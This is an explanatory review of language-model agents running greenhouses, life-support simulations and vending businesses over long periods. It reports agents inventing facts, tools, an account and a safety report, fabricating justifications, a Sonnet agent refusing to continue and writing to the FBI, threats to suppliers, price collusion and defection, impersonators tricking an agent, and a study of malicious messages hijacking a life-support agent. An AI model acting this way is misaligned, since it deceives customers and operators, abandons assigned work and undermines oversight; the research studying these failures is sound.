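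Four models might catch mistakes that one would miss, but they might also all make the same mistakes, and Nicolay's farm has no plant run by a single model for comparison. Visitors' suggestions also make the result harder to interpret. If a visitor who knows about tomatoes recommends less water and the council agrees, that visitor is partly responsible for the plant's health. Bos himself wonders whether the system is overkill. One of his readers liked the project but could not tell whether it was interesting because of the language models or just because a computer was growing a plant.

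*The Agent Goes Autonomous* (2026) is a more useful record, although the project had no plants yet. It is a blogger's log of Claude Code running on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, in a room intended for growing plant cultures. Every 15 minutes the agent read the temperature and humidity, looked at the recent trend, decided whether to act and wrote a log entry. Its instructions were to aim for 20–25 °C and to turn the heater on below 20 °C, as a thermostat would.

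The heater switch had not arrived during the first 17 hours, so the agent could not have affected the temperature. The temperature still stayed between 21.7 and 24.3 °C, within the target range, and the blogger rated temperature control as ready after reviewing this period. If the switch had been connected, the same readings would have looked like excellent control by an AI. Sol's tent may have been harder to keep in range than this room, but nobody ran the tent without Claude to find out.

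The agent did flag a real problem, though a cheap humidity alarm would have caught it too. Humidity fell below the 40% minimum in about an eighth of the readings, and the agent logged a warning in nine consecutive checks.

The agent missed a subtler fault. When it asked for the last hour of data, a mistake in the database query returned every reading since the computer had started. At one reading every 30 seconds, an hour should give about 120, but the agent received 497 and analysed roughly four hours of data as if they were one. Nothing crashed or raised an error, and the blogger found the mistake while reading the log. It did no harm because the room was stable, but an agent that treats a four-hour fall in temperature as a one-hour fall could easily turn the heating up too far.

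The 61 checks cost $7.42, or about 12 cents each. At one check every 15 minutes, that is $11.67 a day and nearly $1,200 for a run as long as Sol's. In 72% of the checks, the agent opened and edited its log file instead of adding a line at the end, which roughly doubled the cost of those checks. The blogger expected a fix to cut the cost to $6.72 a day, which is still expensive for a thermostat.

The log also describes a smaller version of Sol's failure. After the Raspberry Pi lost power, the database server restarted automatically but the agent did not, and the blogger had to write a startup service for it. In both projects, the agent stopped because of a fault in the system running it. Reasoning about plants doesn't help with such faults, but a watchdog, a simple program that restarts whatever has stopped, can.

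### GPT-4o in an acrylic box

Laboratory experiments can test more directly how well a language model replaces a thermostat. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to control the temperature of a miniature greenhouse, a 50 × 50 × 60 cm acrylic box containing a live plant. The model set the power of a 100-watt heater in steps of 5% and turned a fan on or off. It did this without an intermediate set-point controller, so it had more direct control than the agents in most greenhouse studies.

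Rasheed and colleagues compared three kinds of controller:

- The simplest received only the current, target and outside temperatures and replied with settings for the heater and fan.
- The second could also search a database of earlier experiments and copy settings that had worked.
- The third could try out settings in a predictive model before choosing one.

One of the predictive models combined physics with a neural network:

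rate of temperature change = heating power ÷ (air density × volume × specific heat) − airflow × (inside − outside temperature) ÷ volume + learned correction

The correction is large. The first term alone ignores the heat that the walls absorb and lose, so it implies that full power would warm the air in the box by about 0.5 °C per second. With the correction, the model predicted a rise of about 2 °C in ten minutes.

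All the controllers followed a changing target temperature. The most accurate were the one with the database and one with a purely data-driven predictor, an LSTM neural network. The simplest controller was almost as accurate when prompted to use the fan sparingly. Extra tools changed how GPT-4o used the heater more than they improved its accuracy. Rasheed and colleagues chart the errors without giving the numbers. They report no repeated runs, so it is unclear whether the small differences were due to chance.

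A language model's clearest advantage was that an operator could change its goal in plain words. When the prompt prioritized using the fan less, every controller used it less. The controllers with predictive models then followed a falling target less accurately, because the fan was the main way to cool the box.

A companion paper by Rasheed, Ravik and San, *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), compares language models in the same box with two established methods, reinforcement learning and model predictive control. The latter plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. The paper credits predictive control with robust and predictable performance, reinforcement learning with adaptability, and language models with flexible interaction with people, which is separate from how well they hold a temperature.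 Neither paper tests an ordinary thermostat.

The published examples suggest that a thermostat would have been a serious competitor. In one of them, the box was at 27 °C, the air outside was at 23 °C and the target was 30 °C. GPT-4o tried four heater settings in a predictive model, with the fan off. It did this once with the LSTM and once with the hybrid model:

| Heater power | LSTM prediction (°C) | Hybrid prediction (°C) |
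|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.80 | 27.60 |
| 50% | 28.43 | 28.43 |
| 80% | 28.93 | 28.83 |
| 100% | 30.08 | 28.97 |

With the LSTM, GPT-4o chose 80% power. Its published reasoning says this setting came closest to 30 °C, but the LSTM predicted that full power would come within a tenth of a degree and that 80% would fall more than a degree short. GPT-4o also argued that full power might overshoot the target, which is a legitimate concern. Rasheed and colleagues print shortened versions of the model's reasoning, so the shortening could have introduced the false comparison. They still present 80% as the best choice, although a single line of conventional code would have picked the setting with the smallest predicted error of the four.

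In another example, which Rasheed and colleagues label a failure, GPT-4o had to raise the temperature from 28.4 to 31 °C, using an earlier experiment as a guide. It looked up when that experiment had taken place but never retrieved the measurements. It then set the heater to 75%, turned the fan on, and justified this with "historical data" that it had not seen. The air outside was at 22.6 °C, and at full speed the fan can replace all the air in the box in about eight seconds, so it worked against the heater. A thermostat would have turned on only the heater. Rasheed and colleagues recommend a check that blocks any action until the evidence for it has arrived.

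These experiments lasted only hours. The recordings used to train the predictive models averaged about three and a half hours, and the earlier experiment in the database lasted six. The controllers also needed only the latest temperatures or a short search of past data to make each decision. The results therefore help show whether a language model can choose a sensible heater setting, but not whether it would still do so in the tenth week of growing a crop.

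## Life support in real and simulated habitats

GPT-4o had to control only one temperature, in an acrylic box surrounded by ordinary room air. A sealed habitat for people is harder to run because the crew depends on recycled air and water, and a mistake can kill them. In 2001 and 2002, NASA used conventional AI software for more than a year to run a water-recycling system designed for such habitats. No published run appears to show a language model keeping a habitat livable for weeks, even in a simulator.

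### How a fault spreads

The crew of a habitat uses oxygen and breathes out carbon dioxide. Plants or machines remove the carbon dioxide and supply new oxygen. A treatment system turns waste water back into drinking water, crops may provide some of the food, and almost everything needs electricity. Each of these loops has a balance, much like the water balance of the soil in the irrigation study:

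oxygen tomorrow = oxygen today + oxygen from plants + oxygen from machines − oxygen used by the crew − other losses

The life support systems in a habitat depend on each other. On the International Space Station, the water system also supplies the machine that makes oxygen, as Carter, Pruitt and colleagues describe in *Status of ISS Water Management and Recovery* (2016). The machine splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, using about 1.1 kg of water for each kilogram of oxygen. A fault in the water treatment can therefore cause an oxygen shortage.

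A power cut in a habitat with crops would affect several life-support loops at once. When the lamps go out, the plants stop producing oxygen and start using it. Carbon dioxide builds up because the machine that removes it has no power. The pumps also stop, so the crew has to rely on stored water.

Other faults spread more slowly because the air and the tanks hold reserves, so a fault in one loop may take hours or days to affect another. This delay leaves time for a repair but makes the cause harder to find. *Multi-scale modeling of advanced life support systems* (Manders, Bell and colleagues, 2005) lists these different speeds among the difficulties of modelling life support, along with effects that are not proportional to their causes.

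### Biosphere 2's missing oxygen

An operator who knows all the loops can still miss a process that nobody planned for. This happened in Biosphere 2, a sealed 3.2-acre complex in southern Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. Its plants and soil were supposed to recycle the air, but oxygen fell by an average of about 140 parts per million a day. A drop that small is hard to notice from one day to the next, but over 475 days it added up to almost 7 percentage points, about a third of the oxygen in normal air. The project added oxygen from outside on day 475, according to SIMOC's *BIOSPHERE 2*, a guide to a simulation of the mission.

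People and soil microbes give off about as much carbon dioxide by volume as the oxygen they use, but the air contained too little carbon dioxide to account for the lost oxygen. *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions* (1993), a message apparently written inside the complex after sixteen months, describes the missing oxygen as one of the project's biggest mysteries. The carbon dioxide that the crew's system had removed from the air explained only about a fifth of the deficit. One theory was that the oxygen had reacted with substances such as iron. Another was that microbes had used it to break down organic matter in the soil, and that the resulting carbon dioxide had turned into a solid.

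The soil theory was nearly right. Hawkins (2023), the lead developer of the simulation, recounts how a research paper solved the puzzle in January 1994, after the mission had ended. Soil microbes were using more oxygen and giving off more carbon dioxide than anyone had expected, and the building's concrete was absorbing more carbon dioxide than expected. The concrete therefore hid the buildup of carbon dioxide that would normally have revealed the microbes' activity. The oxygen loss was noticeable partly because Biosphere 2 was tightly sealed. It leaked less than 10% of its air a year, and in a leakier building fresh air would have replaced much of the missing oxygen.

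The project needed only an oxygen sensor and a supply of oxygen to keep the crew safe. Finding the cause of the oxygen loss was much harder, because someone had to notice that the balances of two gases did not agree and then suspect a building material. On Mars, where nobody can deliver more oxygen, an agent would need to both keep the crew safe and find the cause.

Few simulators test whether an agent can discover a process that its instructions don't mention. *SlowLab* hides the properties of each greenhouse, but the same equations apply at every site. To recreate the problem at Biosphere 2, a designer would have to add such a process.

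### NASA's layered control software

Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston started using AI software for life support in 1995. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery (2003), in *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System*, describe four tests:

| Test | Length | What the software did | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with a chamber of wheat, 1995 | 15 days | Monitored the wheat's climate and nutrients and gave warnings | Three shifts a day |
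| Four people, 1997 | 91 days | Moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between chambers and tanks, and scheduled planting, harvests and waste burning | Three shifts a day |
| One water-treatment unit, from 1999 | 450 days | Controlled the unit | Three shifts a day |
| Complete water-recovery system, 2001–2002 | About 16 months | Controlled four connected units | Mostly remote checks every six hours |

The software, called 3T, had three layers:

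- The bottom layer read the sensors and operated the pumps and valves.
- The middle layer, called the sequencer, chose procedures from a library to suit the state of the equipment. To flush out concentrated waste water, for example, it started one pump, stopped another and turned two valves in a fixed order.
- The top layer, the planner, could reason about goals, resources and timing.

A layer that could not do its job reported the failure to the layer above, which could try another method or shut the equipment down safely. Engineers wrote the procedures by hand.

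The complete system had more than 200 sensors and devices. Volunteers supplied urine and water from showers and hand-washing. Bacteria removed organic matter and ammonia, membranes removed salts, an evaporator recovered water from the remaining brine, and a final unit brought the water to drinking standard. The volunteers did not live in a sealed habitat with this equipment, so a failure could ruin the experiment but not endanger a crew.

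The engineers had planned for faults to spread harmlessly. If the membrane unit shut down, the evaporator and the final unit ran out of water to process and switched to standby. The bacterial unit's tank began to fill, so its feed pump slowed and eventually stopped. Each unit responded mainly to its own inputs. One of the few exceptions was the membrane unit, which monitored the level in the bacterial unit's tank to make sure there was enough water to draw on.

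### What "unattended" meant

Bonasso and colleagues consider the test a resounding success because the software ran unattended for 98.75% of the test period, or 6,684 of 6,768 hours. Those 6,768 hours are 282 days rather than sixteen months, and they match the main part of the test, which ran from a restart in March 2001 to 25 December.

Even during those 282 days, the system depended on people. An engineer checked the data every six hours, including at weekends. Hardware failures halted the system about 25 times during the test, and staff had to restart it. They also recalibrated sensors, replaced the evaporator's wick about every 45 days and changed procedures while the system was running. The 98.75% therefore measures how reliably the software ran between interventions, not whether the system could have run for nine months without them.

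Some of the worst failures came from the control computers. In spring 2000, while the team was testing the first two units, a failing power supply caused the computers to reset, which set the pump speeds to zero. The bacteria could survive for only five or six hours without fresh waste water, so when a reset happened after the last check at about 11 pm, the colonies were dead by morning. After the first failure, it took two weeks to establish new ones.

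The team eventually disconnected the control software and ran the pumps at fixed settings, because it considered a broken pump less likely than another software failure. After replacing the power supply, the team waited two weeks before reconnecting the software. People kept watch around the clock until the software was shown to work by detecting a failed pump.

Another fault occurred about every six weeks, when a corrupted data packet stopped the sequencer. Its unread messages piled up, and after about an hour the communications server crashed, which made the bottom layer fail too. The pumps kept running at their last settings. A greenhouse can often tolerate old set-points for a while, but here they caused damage. In one case, a pump emptied its tank and pushed air into the filters of the final unit. In another, the membranes sucked in air at high pressure, which ruined them.

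The engineers solved this problem with a watchdog timer. If the bottom layer received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, it put its unit into a safe state, for example by switching off the evaporator's heaters. The timers protected the system from network failures for the rest of the test. There were also five or six power cuts. To make restarts faster, the engineers had the software save the state of the system every 30 seconds, so that it could resume from the right point.

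In total, the team replaced almost every computer in the control system. All the software it had written also leaked memory, gradually using it up without releasing it. Such leaks are easy to miss in a short test because they may take weeks to cause trouble.

### How little the planner did

The four units needed little coordination, so the system rarely needed a planner, and the engineers running the test made most of the high-level decisions. The top layer became useful about halfway through the test, when bacteria started to clog the eight coils of tubing in which they grew. Staff had been clearing the tubes by turning up the airflow by hand, increasingly at night and at weekends, and could no longer keep up. The engineers added a scheduler that checked the pressure in each tube every hour and cleaned the tubes that most needed it. By the end, it was cleaning one tube an hour around the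 clock, although a few tubes still needed manual help.

Bonasso and colleagues credit the scheduler with keeping the bacteria alive in the second half of the test, though they call the task a simple scheduling problem. Bonasso's *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing* describes a later use of 3T in a year-long test of a waste-water distiller, where people could again take over any part of the process.

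A language model would fit best in the top layer, where decisions are slow and mistakes are easier to block. The water test suggests that this layer has little to do in a well-designed plant when everything works. People did the harder work of diagnosing faults. Sensors, a blower and a pump wore out slowly, often with symptoms that came and went, and the team needed about six months to learn to tell reliably whether such a problem came from the hardware or the software.

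People also had to find better settings. The software initially cleaned the membranes every eight cycles, or 36 hours. The engineers experimented for more than a week and a half before settling on every four cycles. The best interval changed with the age of the membranes and the flow of water, so they sometimes had to find a new one after only a month. An agent that could handle these tasks would add to what 3T could do, which already included starting pumps in the right order.

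### Four simulators

Simulators let researchers test a controller without risking a crew. Four of them cover quite different parts of the problem:

| Simulator | What it models | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| BioSim | Crew, crops, water, air, food processing and power, with malfunctions | Testing controllers |
| HabSim | Damage that spreads through a habitat, its detection and its repair | Studying resilience |
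| SIMOC | Air, water, power, crops and the crew's health | Education and habitat design |
| Agent Mars | The staff and machines of a Mars base and how they coordinate | Comparing forms of organisation |

BioSim is the most direct descendant of the NASA work. *Simulating Advanced Life Support Systems for Integrated Controls Research* (Kortenkamp and Bell, 2003) describes it as a simulator designed for testing controllers, with simulated sensors that a program can read and actuators it can operate. The simulator also includes random events. TRACLabs' *BioSim* lists machine learning, reliability and mission analysis among the simulator's uses.

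Learned control of life support also predates language models. Quasny and Pyeatt (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Control of a Simulated Life Support System*, trained a controller for water recovery in a simulated habitat. The controller extended missions enough that they no longer ended for lack of water. Better control of one life-support loop can therefore lengthen a mission only until another loop fails.

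*HabSim* (Vaccino, Lund and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fire in a lunar habitat, its effects on other parts of the habitat, and how the habitat detects and puts it out. The simulation combines detailed physics for some processes with simpler rules for others so that it can run in real time. The paper also classifies 20 earlier studies by whether their models cover the spread, detection, diagnosis and repair of faults. Only four studies cover all of these. HabSim could therefore be useful for testing how well agents find and repair faults.

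SIMOC simulates a habitat hour by hour for up to two years. Users choose the crew, crops, machines and energy supply and see whether the combination works, so it tests a habitat's design more than its daily operation. Its "agents" are components that follow rules, such as plants, people and even concrete, not AI models that make decisions. Staats and Melotti observe in *SIMOC* that fairly simple linear rules interact in non-linear ways, which makes long missions difficult to design. The Biosphere 2 version includes the concrete's uptake of carbon dioxide, which was possible because researchers had already discovered it.

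*Agent Mars* (Wang, 2026) simulates the organisation of a base with 93 agents. Of these, 71 play human roles, from commander to nutritionist, and 22 control equipment such as airlocks and rovers. Messages normally follow a chain of command, with some approved shortcuts, and every machine has a named operator and a backup. The agents work through 13 scripted scenarios, including life-support problems, and receive a combined score for efficiency and robustness. The simulation is useful for comparing ways of sharing authority, but a team could coordinate well and still misjudge how long its oxygen will last.

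None of the four appears to have a published run in which a language model keeps a crew alive for weeks. The closest is a BioSim study in which language models were in charge for about four simulated days.

### A habitat that needs no operator

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) used a modified version of BioSim to study whether malicious messages could turn an agent against its crew. The habitat has five 18,000-litre compartments and four crew members who follow a fixed schedule. Its equipment removes carbon dioxide, produces oxygen, controls the pressure, moves air between compartments and recycles water. The simulation runs for 24 hours before the agent takes over for up to 24 shifts, four simulated hours apart.

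The habitat is stable by default, so its life support deteriorates only if the agent gives a harmful command. An agent that does nothing for four days therefore keeps the crew alive as well as an expert would. Evaluators can use crew survival to detect an agent that does damage, but not to tell whether an agent understands life support.

Deaths are also partly random, because BioSim gives each crew member a small chance of dying in every simulated minute, even when conditions are normal. Of 590 full-length runs where the agent left the main air equipment on, 19 (3.2%) had one to three deaths. A single death is therefore weak evidence of bad management.

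A death by chance is more likely in a longer run. If each run counts as five days, including the first 24 hours, a 60-day run is 12 such periods. The chance of at least one death would be 1 − 0.968^12, or about 32%, even if the agent made no mistakes. This estimate is rough because it assumes a constant risk, and the air was slightly worse than usual in some of the 590 runs. Still, an agent could fail a two-month survival test through bad luck alone or pass it without doing anything.

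A habitat tests an agent's skill only if conditions worsen when nobody manages it. Habdank used deliberately unstable versions in pilot work but left them out of the published analysis. Researchers could add realistic faults from the NASA water test, such as drifting sensors, pumps that wear out and tubes that slowly clog. They could then measure how long an agent takes to find each fault and how much oxygen and water remain at the end, and compare the results with a run in which nobody acts. Bonasso and colleagues offered other researchers the sensor records from the entire water test. If the records still exist, researchers could use them to test whether a language model recognises a failing pump earlier than the engineers did.

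The simulator also needs checking. Habdank describes BioSim as a research approximation, not a validated flight system. During development, simulated crew members briefly disappeared from their compartments, and some flows were the wrong size when the simulation used shorter time steps. Habdank corrected these defects before the main runs. In a run of several months, a small error in a flow could accumulate until it looked like a leak, and an agent might be blamed for a fault in the simulator.

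### People and plants in physical habitats

Physical habitats avoid such errors, but the current ones test people and plants, not AI agents. NASA started the second mission of CHAPEA, its Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog, on 19 October 2025. Four volunteers are due to live in a 3D-printed habitat in Houston for 378 days, until 31 October 2026. They grow crops, maintain the habitat and deal with equipment failures and 22-minute communication delays. NASA is studying how these conditions affect their health and performance.

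The Space Analog for the Moon and Mars (SAM), a sealed habitat at Biosphere 2, comes closer to testing life support. The University of Arizona's *Biosphere 2's SAM to become testing ground for next-generation space habitats* reports that one crew member spent two weeks inside with 144 dwarf pea plants in October 2025. He harvested the peas on day 8 and stayed inside so the team could measure how much carbon dioxide the plants had been removing. The team plans similar tests with other crops and has built a machine that removes carbon dioxide, which it can compare with the plants or run alongside them.

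Sensors in SAM's four compartments continuously send measurements to an online platform. Researchers could use this data to test an agent without giving it any control of the habitat. For example, they could ask it each day to predict the next day's oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, and check whether it can detect an event like the pea harvest from the air measurements alone.

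## Vending machines and the loss of coherence

The crew of Habdank's habitat survives if the agent does nothing, but an idle agent would slowly ruin a shop. Stock sells out, fees fall due every day, and goods arrive days after the agent orders them. Like conditions in a greenhouse or a water system, a shop's stock and money carry over from one decision to the next and change while the agent is busy with something else. Language models have run much the same shop in a simulator and in a real office, so simulated and real performance can be compared.

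### The simulated machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine, which has twelve product slots. It can search the web, send and read emails, and check its bank balance and storage. For physical work, it instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human worker or robot, to fill the slots, collect the cash and change the prices.

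To get stock, the agent emails a wholesaler with the products, quantities, delivery address and account number. The goods arrive in storage a few days later, and an email then tells the agent that they are available. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies. The customers are only a formula:

units sold = base sales × effect of price × effect of day, month and weather × effect of variety + random noise

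Sales can't exceed the stock in the machine. Each tool the agent uses moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

In the standard setting, each model call includes only the latest 30,000 tokens of the run. The agent can save anything older in three places: a scratchpad for free text, a store of labelled facts such as account numbers, and a database that finds notes with a similar meaning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth:

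net worth = cash + cash still in the machine + wholesale value of unsold goods

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. One person also did the task for five hours through a chat interface, with no more information than the models had.

| Operator | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
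| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Much stronger models have since replaced all of those in the table, and Andon Labs lists this version of the benchmark as deprecated. The variation between runs is still informative. Sonnet had by far the best average, yet it sold nothing in at least one run. It increased its net worth in three of five runs, while o3-mini did so in four.

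The human comparison is weak because it consists of one run that reached only day 67. The human gained about $5 a day. The average o3-mini run seems to have lasted about 107 days, which would put its gain at about $4 a day. So the human probably earned money faster than o3-mini, despite finishing below it in the table.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. It went wrong as follows:

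1. The agent ordered goods and expected them on a particular date.
2. It assumed that they had arrived before they actually had. When it told the second agent to fill the machine, there was nothing in storage, and the attempt failed.
3. The agent also got a rule wrong. It believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It had enough cash to pay the fee for more than 200 days.
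4. By message 190, it was searching the web for emergency contacts. It then emailed an executive team that did not exist.
5. At message 245, it announced that the business was closing.
6. The simulator kept charging $2 a day. The agent reported the charges as unauthorised at message 311 and wrote to the FBI about them at message 359.
7. When the harness reminded it to continue, the agent refused, on the grounds that the business was dead and the matter was now one for the police. Its later replies imitated entries in a crime database and a declaration by the universe.

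The run ended at message 1,076, so more than three quarters of it came after the agent had announced the closure. Backlund and Petersson point out that a human could easily have recovered by waiting for the delivery email or checking the storage again later. The agent was less likely to do this because it believed its business had closed and so had no reason to check for stock.

The score hardly reflects this collapse. The clock moves only when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that refuses to act also stops paying fees. Every Sonnet run ended with at least $476, more than the average for four of the other models.

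Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson describe began with the same mistake about deliveries, but they developed differently. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness couldn't carry out, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before its goods arrived, and then emailed the supplier every day to demand a refund, shortening the deadline in its threats from 30 days to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash had declared the business a failure by message 245, but it recovered more than 800 messages later, when it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

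### Was the context window full?

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the collapses coincided with the context reaching the harness's limit of 30,000 tokens. For nine models, they compared the average day the context filled up with the average day sales stopped. Sonnet's context was full on day 51, but the model kept selling until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its context was full. The correlation across the nine models was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing inputs can't be the only explanation for the collapses.

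The low correlation depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its context on day 111, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.81. The model's average and lowest scores are identical, which suggests they come from a single run. Even a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that a full context causes collapse, because an agent that sends few messages per simulated day takes more days to fill its context and probably more days to go wrong.

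The test also provides little evidence about forgetting. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their context had filled, when the harness was already dropping old messages, so they may have lost facts they needed. The data do not fully support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits". The Sonnet run that ended with the FBI is better evidence for that view, because it went wrong within 18 days, while Sonnet's context took 51 days to fill on average.

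In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents given 60,000 tokens of context did worse than agents given 10,000, so more context alone did not solve the problem, at least for a small model from 2024.

### Vending-Bench 2

In the successor, a run lasts 365 simulated days instead of 2,000 messages. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, some suppliers now work against the agent, deliveries may be late or fail completely, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year. Unsold goods no longer count, so an agent benefits from running down its stock in December.

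In September 2026, the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page showed these averages over five runs:

| Model | Money after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |

The scores can't be compared with those from 2025 because the run length, obstacles and scoring have all changed. The difference between the two Claude models is too small to mean much.

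The small spread in final balances implies that none of the five models' 25 runs ended with no money. If one of GPT-6 Astra's five runs had, the standard deviation would be at least half the average, or about $7,800, but the published figure is $1,074. The same reasoning applies to the other four models, and it still holds if the ± values are standard errors. In 2025, by contrast, even the best model had a run without a single sale. An agent in the newer runs may still have lost coherence for a few weeks and recovered, which the final balance would not show.

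The leading models are still far from the best possible result. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. The estimate does not come from a person running the machine for a year. The leading agents now finish the year with money in the bank, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from buying and pricing rather than collapses.

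An agent can earn a high balance without behaving well. In a competitive version of the benchmark, agents run neighbouring machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. The article also says Claude Opus 5 finished first with $11,182. That is exactly its score on the ordinary benchmark, so the article may have given the result from the wrong test.

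### Agents that did not survive the year

*EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models in three simulated businesses for up to 365 days: a shop based on Vending-Bench, a freelance career, and an online platform. The shop fails if it has no money and makes no sales for a set number of days. The freelancer fails by running out of money or energy, or by becoming too stressed. The platform fails if it has too few daily users.

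Some agents' shops failed before the end of the year. Their lines break off early in the paper's chart of daily results, but the chart shows only the better models, and Hu and colleagues don't count the failures. The average scores don't show them either, because a failed shop can have a similar final value to one that survived with little money.

The shops' average net worth ranged from $475 for GPT-5 Mini to $11,275 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 Mini nevertheless earned the most as a freelancer, while three other models earned nothing. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. Gemini 3 Flash averaged $5,675 in the shop, with a standard deviation of $4,127.

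Extra memory helped more here than in Vending-Bench. Hu and colleagues gave two Gemini models four kinds of memory, one at a time, and the average value of the shop rose in all eight cases. Gemini 3 Pro improved most with a searchable record of its past experiences, reaching $18,939. Gemini 3 Flash did best with a store of recent messages, reaching $10,099. The ranking of the four kinds is uncertain because results varied so much between runs.

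In the main results from Hu and colleagues' paper, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 surpassed the human experts on the simulated platform, with 1,572 daily users against their average of 1,404. Hu and colleagues nevertheless write that four models did.

### A real shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, searched for suppliers, chose the stock, set the prices, talked to customers on Slack and kept notes. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and also acted as the wholesaler, though the agent did not know they were the wholesaler.

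The shop lost money. Its largest loss came from metal cubes, which employees had started ordering as a joke. The agent quoted prices without checking the cost and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

The agent repeatedly gave in to requests for discounts. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when almost all the customers worked at Anthropic. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Its failure to stick to this decision was a loss of coherence, though a much less dramatic one than writing to the FBI.

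On 31 March 2025, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

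The agent returned to normal after noting that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting at which security staff said someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. No such meeting took place, but the false note apparently helped end the episode. Anthropic does not know what triggered it.

### Seven machines without a meaningful profit

Andon Labs had also installed machines at other technology companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, six language models and more than 500 customers. Total sales exceeded $14,000, but no agent made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

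The most expensive idea was a "Happy Hour" in which a Claude Sonnet 4 agent sold everything for $1. It accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50 credits for $1 each, and one customer bought a thousand. The agent estimated that the orders would have cost about $493,000 to fulfil and brought in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance only after someone questioned whether the offer was viable, and then cancelled the orders.

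Agents also invented facts to satisfy customers. An agent based on GPT-5 described a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart. When an Andon Labs founder doubted that the tool existed, the agent gave the tool's name and listed its inputs. Another agent made up a four-person pricing team and later a safety inspection report.

In another incident, customers copied the name of an Andon Labs employee on Slack and got an agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The harness showed only names, so the agent could not tell the employee from an impostor. Nobody received a cheap laptop, because a human had to approve every purchase.

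### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that later that year the shop's agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It now had a database of customers and orders, a web browser, a reminder tool and a way to collect payment before ordering. The stock list now always included the price the agent had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. By December the business had expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses had become rare.

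Anthropic considers mandatory procedures one of the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, the agent had to look up the price and delivery time. It then quoted customers higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Like the rule that an irrigation agent can't exceed the soil's capacity, this procedure did not depend on the model's judgement in the moment.

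Supervision by another agent was less successful. Anthropic added a "CEO" agent that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. However, the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which reduced revenue. Some nights the two agents exchanged increasingly grandiose messages about "eternal transcendence". Both agents ran on the same model, so the CEO shared many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct.

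The improvement in profit can't be attributed to any single change, because the model, tools and instructions all changed over the same period. Andon Labs also bought a laser engraver that made the metal cubes cheaper to customise, and Anthropic's employees had grown tired of asking for discounts. The Wall Street Journal's newsroom was a harder test because its reporters were still interested in tricking the agents. According to Futurism, an agent there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke.

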